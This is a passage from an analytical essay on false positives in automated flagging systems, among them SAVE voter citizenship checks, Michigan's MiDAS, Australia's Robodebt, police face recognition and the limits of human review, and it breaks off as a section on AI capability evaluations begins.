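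A face match can identify someone but cannot establish their immigration status. Even if the app identified a naturalised citizen correctly, it could still pull up an outdated file, as SAVE did with voters.

Treating the match as definitive also hides errors. If no document can overrule the app, a person it has wrongly identified has little chance of proving the mistake on the spot, and the agency will record few false positives even if there are many. In Oregon the mistake was obvious because the app returned two different names for the same person. If it had returned the same wrong name twice, the agents might have had no reason to doubt it.

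The department's most recent known policy on face recognition, from 2023, bars agencies from using a match as the sole basis for enforcement action. EPIC asked whether that policy was still in force and pointed out that CBP and the TSA check a person's identity documents when there is a problem with a match. ICE's approach is therefore unusual even within the department.

If ICE merely didn't know the app's error rate, it should welcome a birth certificate, which takes a minute to read and might prevent a wrongful arrest. Even if it were indifferent to false positives, it would have some reason to look at the certificate, since wrongful arrests waste staff time. An instruction to trust the app anyway suggests either that ICE believes documents are very often fraudulent or that it gives very little weight to the people it misidentifies. I think the second explanation is more likely, mostly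 because suspected fraud would still be a reason to investigate rather than to treat the app as the final word.

### How far the comparison goes

The Met's figures show that face recognition in a crowd need not produce mostly false flags. The Cardiff deployment shows that a major vendor's software doesn't guarantee good results, and the laboratory's tests show that small changes in the threshold can make a large difference with the same algorithm.

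The London and ICE deployments are much harder to compare with each other. The Met looks for about 18,000 listed people, so nearly everyone who passes should produce no match, while ICE tries to identify whoever is in front of the agent. The cameras, galleries and consequences also differ. The Met has published thousands of outcomes, whereas the Oregon case is a single incident with no count of total scans, and even an app that made one mistake in 100,000 scans would eventually produce a similar incident.

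The Met is being more cautious with its own version of the technology. It has announced a six-month trial of face searches started by officers, limited to a small number of trained users, before it considers wider use. Metropolitan Police policy allows these searches to help identify someone or to assess the risk a detained person poses. The trial would be a closer comparison with Mobile Fortify than the camera vans are, if the force publishes the results in as much detail as it does for the vans.

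Publishing results probably helps, but it is hard to say how much. Critics could attack the Oxford Circus result because they had the numbers, and their criticism gave the Met a reason to improve. But a force with good figures is also more willing to publish them. A low false positive count is also weak evidence that the cameras are useful. Liang reported that the London station trial had led directly to no arrests after scanning 500,000 faces. At the Met's rate, that many scans would have produced about 300 correct flags, or 30 with a watchlist a tenth as long.

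The Met's good record also depends on its match threshold. No law prevents the Met from changing it, or South Wales Police from changing theirs, which is usually 0.62. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live face recognition, has suggested lowering the Met's threshold in an emergency such as a terrorist attack in progress. That could well be justified, since missing an attacker would be far worse than a few mistaken stops, but no law specifies when the force would have to raise it again.

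## Mass record checks that leave the flagged person to disprove the flag

In a mass record check, the deployer compares two databases, such as a voter roll and a set of citizenship records, and flags everyone whose entries disagree. The people flagged aren't present, so they can't correct a mistake on the spot, as someone wrongly flagged by London's cameras can by showing a passport to the officer who stops them. The deployer presumes that they have broken a rule, writes to them, and gives them a few weeks to prove otherwise. If it hears nothing, it treats the flag as correct.

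Leaving the flagged person to disprove the flag saves the deployer the cost of checking it. A clerk may need an hour to check a flag, while a letter costs little more than a stamp. In the threshold model, this lowers the deployer's cost per flag, so an indifferent deployer can afford to flag many more people.

### What an unanswered letter does to the figures

Suppose a deployer counts a flag as false only when the person sends proof in time. Then

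recorded share of false flags = true share of false flags × share of wrongly flagged people who send proof

| Flags that are really false | Recorded as false if 10% of the wrongly flagged send proof | If 30% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 90% | 9% | 27% | 72% |

A system that is wrong nine times out of ten can therefore have a recorded precision of 91%. Statisticians call this non-response bias. A deployer that shortens the deadline or writes to old addresses will see its recorded error rate fall, because replying gets harder.

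Not responding is some evidence that a voter isn't a citizen, since citizens have more reason to answer a letter about their right to vote, but many people don't answer official letters. FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports that Utah wrote to 486 voters whose citizenship it couldn't verify and got 52 responses. If Utah had cancelled the registration of everyone who didn't respond, its records would have shown 434 correct flags even if all 486 people were citizens.

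### Rebuilding SAVE in a hurry

SAVE, the federal system that many US states now use to check voters' citizenship, began in 1987 as a way to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. According to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026), election offices rarely used it before 2025 because they had to pay for each search, enter one person at a time and supply an immigration number that they seldom had. SAVE also returned no information on citizens born in the United States.

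The Brennan Center notes that under the old system, if the first search identified someone as a noncitizen, agreements with the federal government required election offices to request a second, manual search of other databases. Agencies sometimes skipped this step, and GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* tabulated how often.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to citizenship data. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of the department that runs SAVE, had 30 days to remake it. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained a recording of a call that June in which David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, said, "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks," and said he was "kind of proud of it." Brian Broderick, who leads the agency's verification division, later denied that the launch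 had been reckless or untested.

The new SAVE could check voters in batches against Social Security records as well as immigration databases, and USCIS later added passport data. By October 2025, states had submitted more than 46 million voter queries. A month later, Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) still described the new system as "nascent and untested", and warned that little thought had gone into protecting the voters it flagged.

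### How SAVE mistakes citizens for foreigners

SAVE first checks Social Security's citizenship data. Immigrants often get a Social Security number long before they become citizens, and their record may still list them as noncitizens afterwards. If it does, SAVE searches other databases. Homeland Security's own files hold some of the most accurate citizenship information, but in late 2025 SAVE could search them only with the person's immigration number, which it couldn't always find. Homeland Security could therefore flag someone as a noncitizen even though it had naturalized them.

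A USCIS fact sheet warns that SAVE may also be unable to confirm the citizenship of people who acquired it as children through their parents' naturalisation. Anthony Nel moved from South Africa to Texas when he was eight and became a citizen this way as a teenager. NPR reports that Nel, who had voted for almost ten years, received a letter giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship. He has a passport, but he didn't want to send a copy and didn't get to the county office in time, so the county cancelled his registration.

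### What the counties found

Missouri began with about 6,000 voters it had some reason to suspect. In early November 2025, USCIS told Missouri and four other states that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, and sent amended results. Missouri passed the amended lists to its counties and told clerks to block the flagged voters from voting while the state checked them. The second voter on Boone County's list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, with help from the clerk's staff.

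In January 2026 the state sent shorter lists. Boone County's fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's fell from 691 to 133. The state did not give a reason, but the most likely one is the new passport data. If the people removed were citizens, at least 81% of St. Louis County's flags were false even after USCIS had corrected the results once.

Screening only suspicious voters should have raised precision, as it did for the contacts of a known target in the city example. It may not have helped much here because the voters who looked suspicious were the same people SAVE gets wrong. For example, an old driver's licence record showing a green card would make a naturalised citizen look suspicious, and SAVE could then make the same mistake by relying on an equally old Social Security record.

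In Texas, SAVE flagged 2,724 of more than 18 million voters. The state had agreed with USCIS to verify further before contacting anyone SAVE did not identify as a citizen. Instead, it sent the names to 177 counties without checking them against its own driver's licence records, which held proof of citizenship for some of the flagged voters. At an hour per name, checking every flag would have taken each county about 15 hours on average.

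ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from 97 of these counties and found that more than 5% of the voters SAVE had flagged were citizens. That is a minimum, because people who ignored the letters may have been citizens too. In Moore County, six of 11 flagged voters were eligible to vote.

The state's records were less complete than critics had hoped. In Travis County, 26 of the 97 flagged voters had registered at the driver's licence office, which should have asked for proof of citizenship or legal presence. The Fulcrum's *Texas flagged some voters as ‘potential noncitizens’* reports that only eight of the 26 had given the office proof of citizenship. Three others on the list had also given it proof, for a total of 11. The Washington Times later attributed a figure of 65 to the county, but the figure of 11 comes from a check of individual files and is probably more reliable.

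### The missing 56 in Denton County

SAVE flagged 84 voters in Denton County, near Dallas. By December 2025, 14 had proved that they were citizens, according to NPR (ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported 12). Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election staff had registered them anyway. The remaining 56, including Nel, hadn't answered, so the county cancelled their registrations.

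If Nel was the only citizen among the 56, then 15 of the 84 flags (18%) were false. If all 56 were citizens, 83% of the flags were false. Frank Phillips, who runs the county's elections, suspects that most of the flagged voters are citizens. The 56 exclude people who admitted on their forms to being noncitizens, because his staff had already picked them out, but they also exclude the citizens who replied.

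Citizens fail to reply for various reasons. Five of the Denton letters came back as undeliverable. In a survey, 7% of adult citizens in Texas, and 12% of those under 30, said they lacked easy access to documents proving their citizenship. In Cameron County, on the Mexican border, a relative of one flagged citizen told the election office that the family was afraid of meeting federal officers if they brought the papers in. Aggressive immigration enforcement can therefore make SAVE look more accurate by scaring wrongly flagged citizens away from submitting proof.

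### Passing the check down the line

Broderick told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that it was up to states to decide what to do about people SAVE couldn't confirm. The Texas secretary of state's office said it had not reviewed the flags because it isn't an investigative agency, and it left the review to the counties. Most of the counties that the director of their association heard from relied on letters to voters. So voters had to do the checking, though they had no access to the databases and often didn't know anything was wrong.

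Election officials also have more to fear from missing a noncitizen than from removing a citizen from the rolls, just as banks have more to fear from failing to report a suspicious customer than from reporting an innocent one. An executive order of March 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting election officials who give ballots to ineligible voters. In July the administration warned states of criminal charges if they knowingly let noncitizens vote, according to *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026).

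A long list of flags can also be politically useful before anyone checks it. That same month, Homeland Security claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Most were applicants whose registrations were on hold while the state investigated, and only about 150 had ever voted. The administration also claimed to have found 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of four states, but *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026) reports that this number rested on preliminary data. SAVE has flagged far fewer people across all the states that use it, so most of the 250,000 must have come from another method or count.

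Many local officials did care about false positives. More than 70 Missouri clerks from both parties signed a letter calling the state's lists "deeply flawed", and the election board in the city of St. Louis followed its lawyer's advice and did not change the status of its flagged voters.

Utah did the checking itself. It first compared its two million voters with driver's licence data, which left 71,314 whose status was unclear. A SAVE check reduced these to 8,836, and staff then reviewed the remaining files by hand and narrowed them to 486 people, to whom the state wrote. In January 2026 Utah announced that it had confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. If it had written to all 8,836 people, with the same response rate and a Texas-style deadline, it would have cancelled about 7,900 registrations, nearly all of them citizens'.

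### One flag in five or one voter in 10,000

The federal government has published the number of flags but not the number of errors. In September 2026 it told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

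The best estimate of SAVE's errors comes from a Bipartisan Policy Center study released in December. It found that 22% of flagged people were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). If that share held nationally, SAVE would have produced about 6,300 false flags, or roughly one for every 10,000 people checked. The same results could then be used to claim, correctly, that SAVE is right 99.99% of the time or that about one in five of its flags is wrong.

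The study found that one in five voters SAVE flagged as noncitizens was a citizen. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, writes instead that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens, which taken literally would mean 13 million false flags.

A SAVE flag is strong evidence by the standards of most screening systems. Even if SAVE catches only half of registered noncitizens, a flag's likelihood ratio would be about 5,000, compared with 4.3 for the "high risk" label on COMPAS's violence score in Broward County. A fifth of SAVE's flags are still wrong because registered noncitizens are so rare.

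The national estimate is rough because the study had detailed data from four jurisdictions, which may not be typical. If half of all flags were false, as they were among the Denton cases that the county resolved, there would be about 14,300 false flags, or one per 4,500 people checked. But SAVE has gained better data since its first searches, so later flags may be more accurate.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. If one in ten of the people checked were a naturalised citizen, and nearly all the false flags fell on that group, their chance of a false flag would be about one in 1,000, while almost everyone else's would be close to zero.

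### The official accuracy rate

SAVE's official accuracy rate, 98% in 2025, covers manual checks by staff, so it isn't the share of flags that were correct. If 2% of flags were false, that would be about 570 nationwide, but St. Louis County's list alone shrank by 558.

It is unclear whether the rate covers many voters. Homeland Security stated in an October 2025 privacy assessment that searches by Social Security number, the kind states use on voter rolls, do not allow the second and third steps of review. Unless that has changed, the 98% may mostly describe other kinds of cases, such as benefit claims. USCIS didn't explain why it had lowered its target from 99% to 97%, though it told Congress that cases had become more complex and it had lost experienced staff.

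### What the courts decided

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the overhaul. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the new version of SAVE, ruling that the government had broken the Privacy Act and two other laws by pooling and disclosing sensitive data. An appeals panel voted two to one to leave her order in place.

On 25 September the Supreme Court lifted the order while the case continues. Federal law forbids states to remove voters systematically in the last 90 days before a federal election but allows inquiries into individuals, and the majority objected that Sooknanan's order prevented those too. Three justices dissented. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the majority had not considered the possible harms, such as states cancelling the registrations of recently naturalised citizens.

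Sooknanan based the ruling on how the government handled the data, while the majority based its reasoning on what the order prevented officials from doing. The government resumed running SAVE without having to publish an error rate.

### The case for SAVE

SAVE's defenders can point out that it flags fewer than 0.1% of voters. It also seems to be more accurate than some of the methods it replaced. In 2019 Texas announced that it had found 95,000 potential noncitizens, but the list included a significant number of naturalised citizens and the state had to abandon the effort. In Iowa, more than 87% of the people on a list of potential noncitizens turned out to be citizens, according to Raw Story's *Iowa claims to find hundreds of noncitizens on voter rolls*. SAVE's 22% is a large improvement on that.

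SAVE also finds people who are not entitled to vote, such as the 14 whom Denton County had registered by mistake. Utah used it again in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones, up from one confirmed case in January. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, expects little effect on how elections are run and possibly a small improvement to the voter rolls.

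The errors may become rarer too. Rosemary Jenks, of the Immigration Accountability Project, is happy with 98% accuracy "for a government program" and compares SAVE with E-Verify, which employers use to check whether new staff may work. E-Verify also had a high error rate at first, but the government now reports that it wrongly flags fewer than two applicants in 1,000. Texas counties must also restore a mistakenly canceled registration as soon as they receive proof.

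That last argument works only if the voter finds out before election day. A flag can also lead to more than a letter, since by March 2026 Homeland Security had referred more than 20,000 flagged names to its criminal investigators. If 22% of those flags were also false, it referred about 4,400 citizens because of outdated records.

The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the only check on citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. That seems right, and Utah's review is a good example of the second use. But the conclusion supports using SAVE only where an official does the next check. If the next step is a letter with a deadline, SAVE is the only check on the citizenship of anyone who doesn't answer.

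### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan went further and automated accusations of fraud. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which compared benefit claims with employers' wage reports. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and in some cases MiDAS spread a quarter's pay evenly across its weeks. Someone who had worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest could then appear to have earned wages while unemployed.

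MiDAS sent these people a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using when they found work. If they didn't answer within about ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without any human decision. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment and interest, so $1,000 of benefits could become a bill of more than $5,000. The state collected by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages.

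The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Some of the people in that 93% may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, but the agency had accused them of fraud, so their flags were false positives.

The state fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million in five years. Unlike most indifferent deployers, the agency made money from its false positives, most of all from people who never replied. The rising income gave officials little reason to ask whether the system worked, though it doesn't prove that they wanted innocent people to pay.

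### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made a similar mistake with people's annual income. Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had only a yearly total. Under Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, the agency divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Both databases are correct, and the false flag comes entirely from the averaging, which works only for people with steady incomes.

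Before Robodebt, staff did more of the checking and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt left the checking to recipients, who might need payslips from a job they had held years earlier. If they didn't produce them, the agency could calculate the debt from their average income.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging would need a change in the law. Officials could therefore have learned of the main defect without testing the scheme's accuracy.

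| | SAVE | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records it compares | Voter rolls and federal citizenship data | Benefit claims and employers' wage reports | Benefit claims and yearly tax records |
| A common source of false flags | Outdated citizenship records | Quarterly pay spread over weeks | Yearly pay spread over fortnights |
| If the person doesn't answer | Many Texas counties cancel the registration | A finding of fraud | A debt based on the average |
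| Money for the deployer | None | Repayments and penalties | Repayments |

### Why such simple systems matter for AI

SAVE looks people up in databases, MiDAS applied fixed rules, and the central calculation in Robodebt was a division by 26, so none of the three needs machine learning. The damage came from the decision to act on a flag unless the person disproved it, and a deployer can make the same decision about flags from an AI model.

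AI could remove many of these errors. A model reading old case files might find a naturalisation record without the immigration number, or notice that someone's wages stopped in December. It could also do the checks that Texas left to its counties, at very little cost. But the deployer still has to want to know whether its flags are correct, and the same model makes it cheaper to compare more databases and send more letters.

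Machine learning adds a problem that the older systems didn't have. Suppose a state trains a model on the outcomes of past record checks, counting everyone whose registration was cancelled as a noncitizen. In Denton County, Nel would go into the training data as a correct flag. The model would learn to flag people who resemble those who don't answer letters, such as people who move often. If the state then tested the model on other cases from the same records, the model would score well because those cases would contain the same mistakes.

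## Whether human review removes the errors

When a deployer sends a flagged person a letter with a deadline, that person has to do the checking. Deployers of face recognition usually promise that a member of staff will check each flag first. *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that a person reviewed every flag in Western Australia's trial. The New York City Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the department's system as a tool that officers combine with human analysis and further investigation. British officials know that their national search algorithm is biased, and they respond in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* by pointing to training and manual safeguards.

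A reviewer is a second test, with a sensitivity and a false positive rate of their own. Deployers seldom measure either.

### The reviewer's error rates

Suppose a reviewer upholds a share t of the correct flags and a share u of the false ones. Then

odds that an upheld flag is correct = odds before review × (t / u)

A good reviewer might uphold 95% of correct flags and 5% of false ones, which multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 19. In the city of a million people, the software produced 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so this reviewer would raise precision from 1% to 16%, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's.

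Now suppose the reviewer is just as skilled but has too many flags to get through, and approves some of them without really looking.

| Flags approved without a real check | Correct flags upheld | False flags upheld | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 500 | 16% |
| 10% | 95 | 1,450 | 6% |
| 50% | 97 | 5,249 | 1.8% |
| 80% | 98 | 8,099 | 1.2% |

A reviewer who approves half of all flags without checking them can remove at most half of the false ones, however carefully they check the rest. At best, this doubles the odds that a flag is correct.

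### Looking at the same two pictures

In face recognition, it is hard to make a reviewer's errors independent of the software's, because the software picks out people who look alike. A reviewer who can easily tell two random strangers apart may be unable to tell a suspect from a stranger whom an algorithm has chosen from millions for their resemblance.

White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues (2015) tested human review in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. People who looked for a given adult in the software's list of candidates were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so training can help, but experience alone apparently didn't.

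A witness may not be independent either. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) describes how a detective can build a photo line-up around the software's choice. The witness then sees one face that the software selected for its resemblance to the culprit, alongside several that don't resemble the culprit. In Detroit, a security contractor picked Robert Williams out of such a line-up for a theft of watches. She had not seen the theft, only the video that police had given to the software. Both the match and the identification used against him therefore came from one blurred recording.

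### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer over other evidence or one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, but those offered the flawed advice scored about 73%, against 85% for those offered sound advice.

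Human reviewers don't always defer to a score. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues analysed a Wisconsin trial that randomised whether a judge saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment score. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions, but the judge didn't simply copy it, and the score alone generally did worse than the judge. A reviewer with two photographs and a similarity score has much less information for checking the score than a judge, who hears from lawyers and reads a case file.

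People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Papesh and Goldinger found a similar effect with faces in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014), where people who rarely saw a mismatched pair overlooked more of the mismatches. Reviewers of a very precise system also rarely see an error. In Western Australia's, only about one flag in 32 is false. Better software still reduces the total number of errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for a reviewer to catch.

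Rare targets can also make people over-suspicious. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers faces and asked which were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to call neutral ones threatening. This is more of a danger with threat scores or "suspicious" behaviour, where the reviewer has to decide what counts as threatening or suspicious, than with face matches, where there is a right answer.

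### Arrests that a phone call might have prevented

US police departments commonly tell officers that a face match is only a lead. The NYPD, for example, calls a match "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". Probable cause is the legal standard police must meet to arrest someone. *Arrested by AI* (Washington Post, 2025) examined 23 departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

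*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes recent wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, to officers who treated the software's candidates as probable cause instead of investigating them. The Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail similarly accuses police in North Dakota of relying on the match with nothing to corroborate it, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). InForum, a North Dakota news site, reported that a Fargo detective reviewed the match by looking at her driving licence photo and social media, and wrote that her facial features, build and hair fitted the suspect. Those all concern her appearance, which the software had already compared. Her bank records, which showed that she had been in Tennessee, were independent evidence.

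In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for public lewdness after a facial recognition search. He is eight inches taller than the man they were looking for. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says that he spent two days in custody and that, according to his lawyer, prosecutors continued the case after the defence offered evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

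In a similar case, police arrested a British man named Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away. He offered them evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but they took him into custody anyway. According to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The second arrest produced another photograph. A false positive can therefore make the next one more likely by adding an innocent person's face to the gallery.

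Nobody knows how common these arrests are. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. The Legal Aid Society, which represented Trevis Williams, says it has seen seven in New York in five years. Detroit has had three, which brings the total for the two places to ten, so the national count must be missing some. Cases tend to become known when the person has a good alibi and a lawyer with time to prove it. If an innocent person without an alibi pleads guilty to get out of jail, the police will record the match as correct.

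### What inspectors found in New York and Britain

Legal Aid Society (2025) asked New York's police inspector general to investigate the NYPD's use of face recognition, citing a wrongful arrest from a false match. The inspector general's office, part of the city's Department of Investigation, found in its report of 17 November 2026 that the NYPD largely complies with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but has gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping.

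The department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025, and nearly 9,000 of them, about a third, went ahead without review by a supervisor, one of the promised checks. CaraComp, relaying a report by the news site Patch, adds that investigators broke department policy by searching with pictures of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects. Such a search can at best find people who resemble the celebrity, and a reviewer who confirms the resemblance has learned almost nothing about the suspect. The inspector general made 17 recommendations. None of the figures shows how many searches produced a wrong name.

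British police use facial recognition to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. A trained operator is supposed to compare the possible matches with the suspect, and an investigating officer is then supposed to check the match again and consider the other evidence. Police ran 291,341 of these retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which summarises an inspection by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them enough.

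Most of those possible matches were probably wrong. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that 81 of 4,006 searches in Scotland, or 2%, led to a positive match or a lead. If the same share of searches across Britain did so, that would be about 5,900 of the roughly 216,000 that returned a candidate. Reviewers would have needed to reject every candidate in the other 97%. This is only a rough guide to how much the system depends on its reviewers, because Scottish police may use it differently.

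A stricter match threshold would leave human reviewers with fewer false matches to reject. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce bias against women and Black people. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. If 2% of searches can yield a real lead, about one in 28 searches with a possible match would have yielded one at the old threshold. At the stricter threshold, it would be about one in nine, even if a quarter of the real leads were lost.

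The forces had a reason to object, because losing a quarter of the leads means failing to identify some offenders. But they treated a longer list of suspects as a benefit in itself, which makes sense only if review reliably removes the extra innocent people. The inspectors' findings give reason to doubt that it does.

Police ran about 250,000 facial recognition searches in 2024, more than ten times as many as in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, and the inspectorate itself had recommended using the technology more. After audits with mixed results, Britain's data protection regulator asked forces in August 2026 for clear senior oversight of the staff who run it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

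### When review works

Human review can be very good. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates, Hu and colleagues gave specialists up to three months to compare 20 difficult pairs of faces and let them use their own tools. The median forensic examiner had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiners judged the pairs without seeing the algorithm's ratings, so combining the two could correct mistakes made by either.

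Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score for each call, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. They could talk to the caller and look up the family's records, and they had the authority to depart from the score. Utah's election staff were in a similar position when they reviewed SAVE's results, because they had files to read and no deadline after which a failure to reply counted as guilt.

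### Green's objection

Governments often respond to a flawed algorithm by requiring a human to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they defer to the algorithm's bad advice and overrule its good advice. The requirement still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the worker who approved the flag takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

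Allegheny County is a partial counterexample, and Michigan's fully automated fraud findings showed that dropping human review can be worse. Green doesn't propose dropping it, but he wants agencies to produce evidence that their planned form of oversight will work, and to submit that evidence for public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Under that rule, the British officials who answered findings of bias by pointing to manual safeguards would have had to show how many false matches their operators catch.

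Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, goes further and argues that police can't be trusted with the technology even if it is accurate. Wrongful arrests support that position less strongly than they support Green's, since many of them might not have happened if officers had followed their department's policy.

### Twenty seconds

The most extreme account of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's *Lavender*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved the use of Lavender's lists for air strikes after officers checked a sample of several hundred flags and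 found about 90% correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

On those figures, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were false positives. Checking that someone is male removes only the women among them. If one false positive in ten was a woman, the check would leave 3,330 and raise precision from 90% to 91%. It would not clear a man who was flagged because he had a militant's name or a militant's old phone, both of which the officers mentioned as sources of error. They also said that the army often struck people at home and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, so one false positive could lead to the deaths of a whole family.

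The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check either account. The accounts differ most on the review. One person spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names could approve them all in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each, which is still a short time for deciding whether to kill someone, would take more than 18 years of full-time work.

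### The deployer designs the review

The deployer decides how many flags a reviewer must handle in a day, whether the reviewer sees any information the software didn't have, and what happens to reviewers who overrule it. Reviewers usually face the same one-sided pressure as banks and watchlist officials, since upholding a false flag rarely gets anyone into trouble.

An indifferent deployer will still pay for review if review saves it money. Suppose nine flags in ten are false and a $50 review would clear 80% of the false ones. Each review then prevents 0.72 wrongful actions on average. If the action is a letter that costs $1, the review saves the deployer only 72 cents, so it isn't worth $50. If the action is an arrest that takes $1,000 of police time, the review saves $720.

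By that reasoning, even an indifferent police force should check an alibi before making an arrest, yet several of the forces above apparently didn't. One explanation is that other people bore most of the burden. A jail in Tennessee, not the police in Fargo, held the grandmother for the first 108 days. An arrest can also count as progress on a case, at least until somebody proves it was a mistake, so a detective may gain from a false positive.

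Reviewers sometimes check more carefully than the deployer wants. ICE told its agents to trust Mobile Fortify over a birth certificate, but an agent could still choose to read the certificate. Missouri's county clerks publicly objected to the state's lists of flagged voters. They had local records to check the lists against, and most of them answer to voters rather than to the state officials who sent the lists. An analyst whose supervisor sets a daily quota of flags has neither advantage.

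## Capability evaluations when a weak system is good enough for the deployer

Reviewers and appeals deal with a system that is already running. A capability evaluation comes earlier. Researchers give an AI model a set of tasks and measure how well it does them, often to help decide whether it is safe to release. When a model does badly at a dangerous task, people usually reason like this:

1. The evaluation shows what the model can do reliably.
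2. Deployers avoid systems that do a task unreliably.
3. So few deployers will use a low-scoring model for the task, and the risk is low.

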